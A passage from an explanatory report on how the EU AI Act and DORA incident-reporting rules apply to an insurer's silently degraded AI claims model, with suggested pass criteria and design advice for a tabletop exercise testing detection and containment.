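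An amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the main high-risk rules for uses such as credit and insurance from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the law did not postpone Article 73, on incident reporting, so that duty still formally starts on 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* accordingly treats incident reporting as already applicable to high-risk AI in regulated products. But the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk were postponed, so it is doubtful that anyone can enforce the duty for credit or insurance before December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly.

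Deployers' duty to report also starts on 2 December 2027. The Commission's draft gives them 24 hours to inform the provider, and if the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, its duties pass to the deployer. Containment could be complicated by the rule that a provider must inform the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause. The draft counts software updates and configuration changes as possible alterations, so participants should save the evidence and send the notice before they restore an old setting.

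DORA's reporting system has been running since 17 January 2025, according to Mondaq's *BaFin publishes its 2026 risks in focus*. Whether it covers silent degradation depends on the definition of an incident. ESMA's *ESAs publish the first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents* (2026) defines one as an unplanned event that compromises the security of network and information systems and harms data or services. A model that makes worse decisions on claims harms a service, but whether it compromises security is debatable. The law covers more than attacks, since system outages made up 51% of the major incidents firms reported for 2025, according to PayTechLaw's *Digital Resilience in Reality*. For banks and payment companies, DORA also has a broader category of payment-related incidents that does not mention security, according to the copy of its definitions in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter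 I*.

If the loss counts as an incident, it could easily be a major one. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), a major incident must affect a critical service and, unless it involves a malicious intrusion, cross at least two further thresholds. Regulated financial services count as critical, and the EBA, the EU's banking authority, has answered that meeting any one of the listed conditions is enough to satisfy the critical-service test. The two-point fault lasts longer than 24 hours, which crosses one threshold. Repeated complaints from different customers would cross another. Whether the fault crosses the threshold of 10% of customers is less clear, because only 2% of claimants get an extra wrong decision but the faulty model processes everyone's claim.

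The regulation's test for loss of data integrity, "non-authorised modification of data", fits a corrupted database better than a model's wrong answer. BaFin's guidance places AI systems within DORA's rules on governance and testing, and JD Supra's *BaFin's Expectations for ICT Risk Management and the Use of AI* advises firms to reassess their incident reporting. An insurer would benefit from asking its supervisor about this case before an exercise. Where DORA already requires a report, the AI Act adds a reporting duty only for breaches of fundamental rights.

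### Pass criteria

The organisers should set targets before the exercise begins. The ones below are suggestions for the insurance example, not regulatory standards.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Suggested target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to detection | Days from the start of the fault until the team establishes, with evidence, that quality has fallen | Within two days of the first audit alarm |
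| Time to containment | Days from detection until no unchecked decision from the degraded model takes effect | Two days |
| Share of affected decisions traced | Affected decisions found, divided by all those the organisers planted in the records | 90% |
| Quality of the fallback | Mistakes on 1,420 old claims, in total and by group | At most 70, with no group much worse off than before |
| Conduct in the control version | Whether the team investigates without stopping a sound model | No full stop, and a correct conclusion within two days of the first alarm |

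The detection target is measured from the alarm because, by chance, one in five insurers will have no alarm by day 34 even if their staff do everything right. The organisers should still report the full time from the start of the fault, since it determines the damage and a long delay may mean that the insurer audits too few claims.

To measure how well a team traces affected decisions, the organisers can plant 200 of them in a copy of the insurer's records. A team that finds 170 has traced 85%, with a margin of error of about five points. The organisers should also count the files the team opened, because a team can find all 200 by opening every file.

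The control version shows whether teams would stop the model regardless of the evidence. If eight of ten teams stop the degraded model and seven of ten stop the sound one, most of them were reacting to the complaints, and fast containment times are little evidence that they detected the degradation.

### How an exercise misleads

Announcing the test as an exercise about a faulty AI model spoils it, because participants then look for the fault from the first minute and the measured time to detection is worthless. It is better to announce a general exercise in running the claims department, with staff shortages, a storm and a software upgrade among the day's events.

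Compressed time has a similar effect. If 41 days pass in an afternoon, a slightly high audit result arrives on its own card and everyone discusses it, whereas at work it would be one line in a weekly report. The organisers can test attention more realistically by changing the model's answer in a few audited cases over several weeks, without changing the decisions customers receive, and seeing whether anyone raises the alarm.

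Teams also tend to get credit for actions they only describe. A team that says it would switch to the backup should have to send old claims to it and show the results. For the look-back, the organisers can pick 50 real decisions from three months earlier and time how long staff take to produce the version, settings, input and output for each.

The person playing the provider can make the exercise too easy by confirming the fault as soon as a participant calls. In the published cases, providers took days or weeks to find the cause, so the role needs a script limited to what the provider would know on that day. Once a team has seen the control version, it will expect one next time, so later exercises need a different fault, and sometimes two at once.
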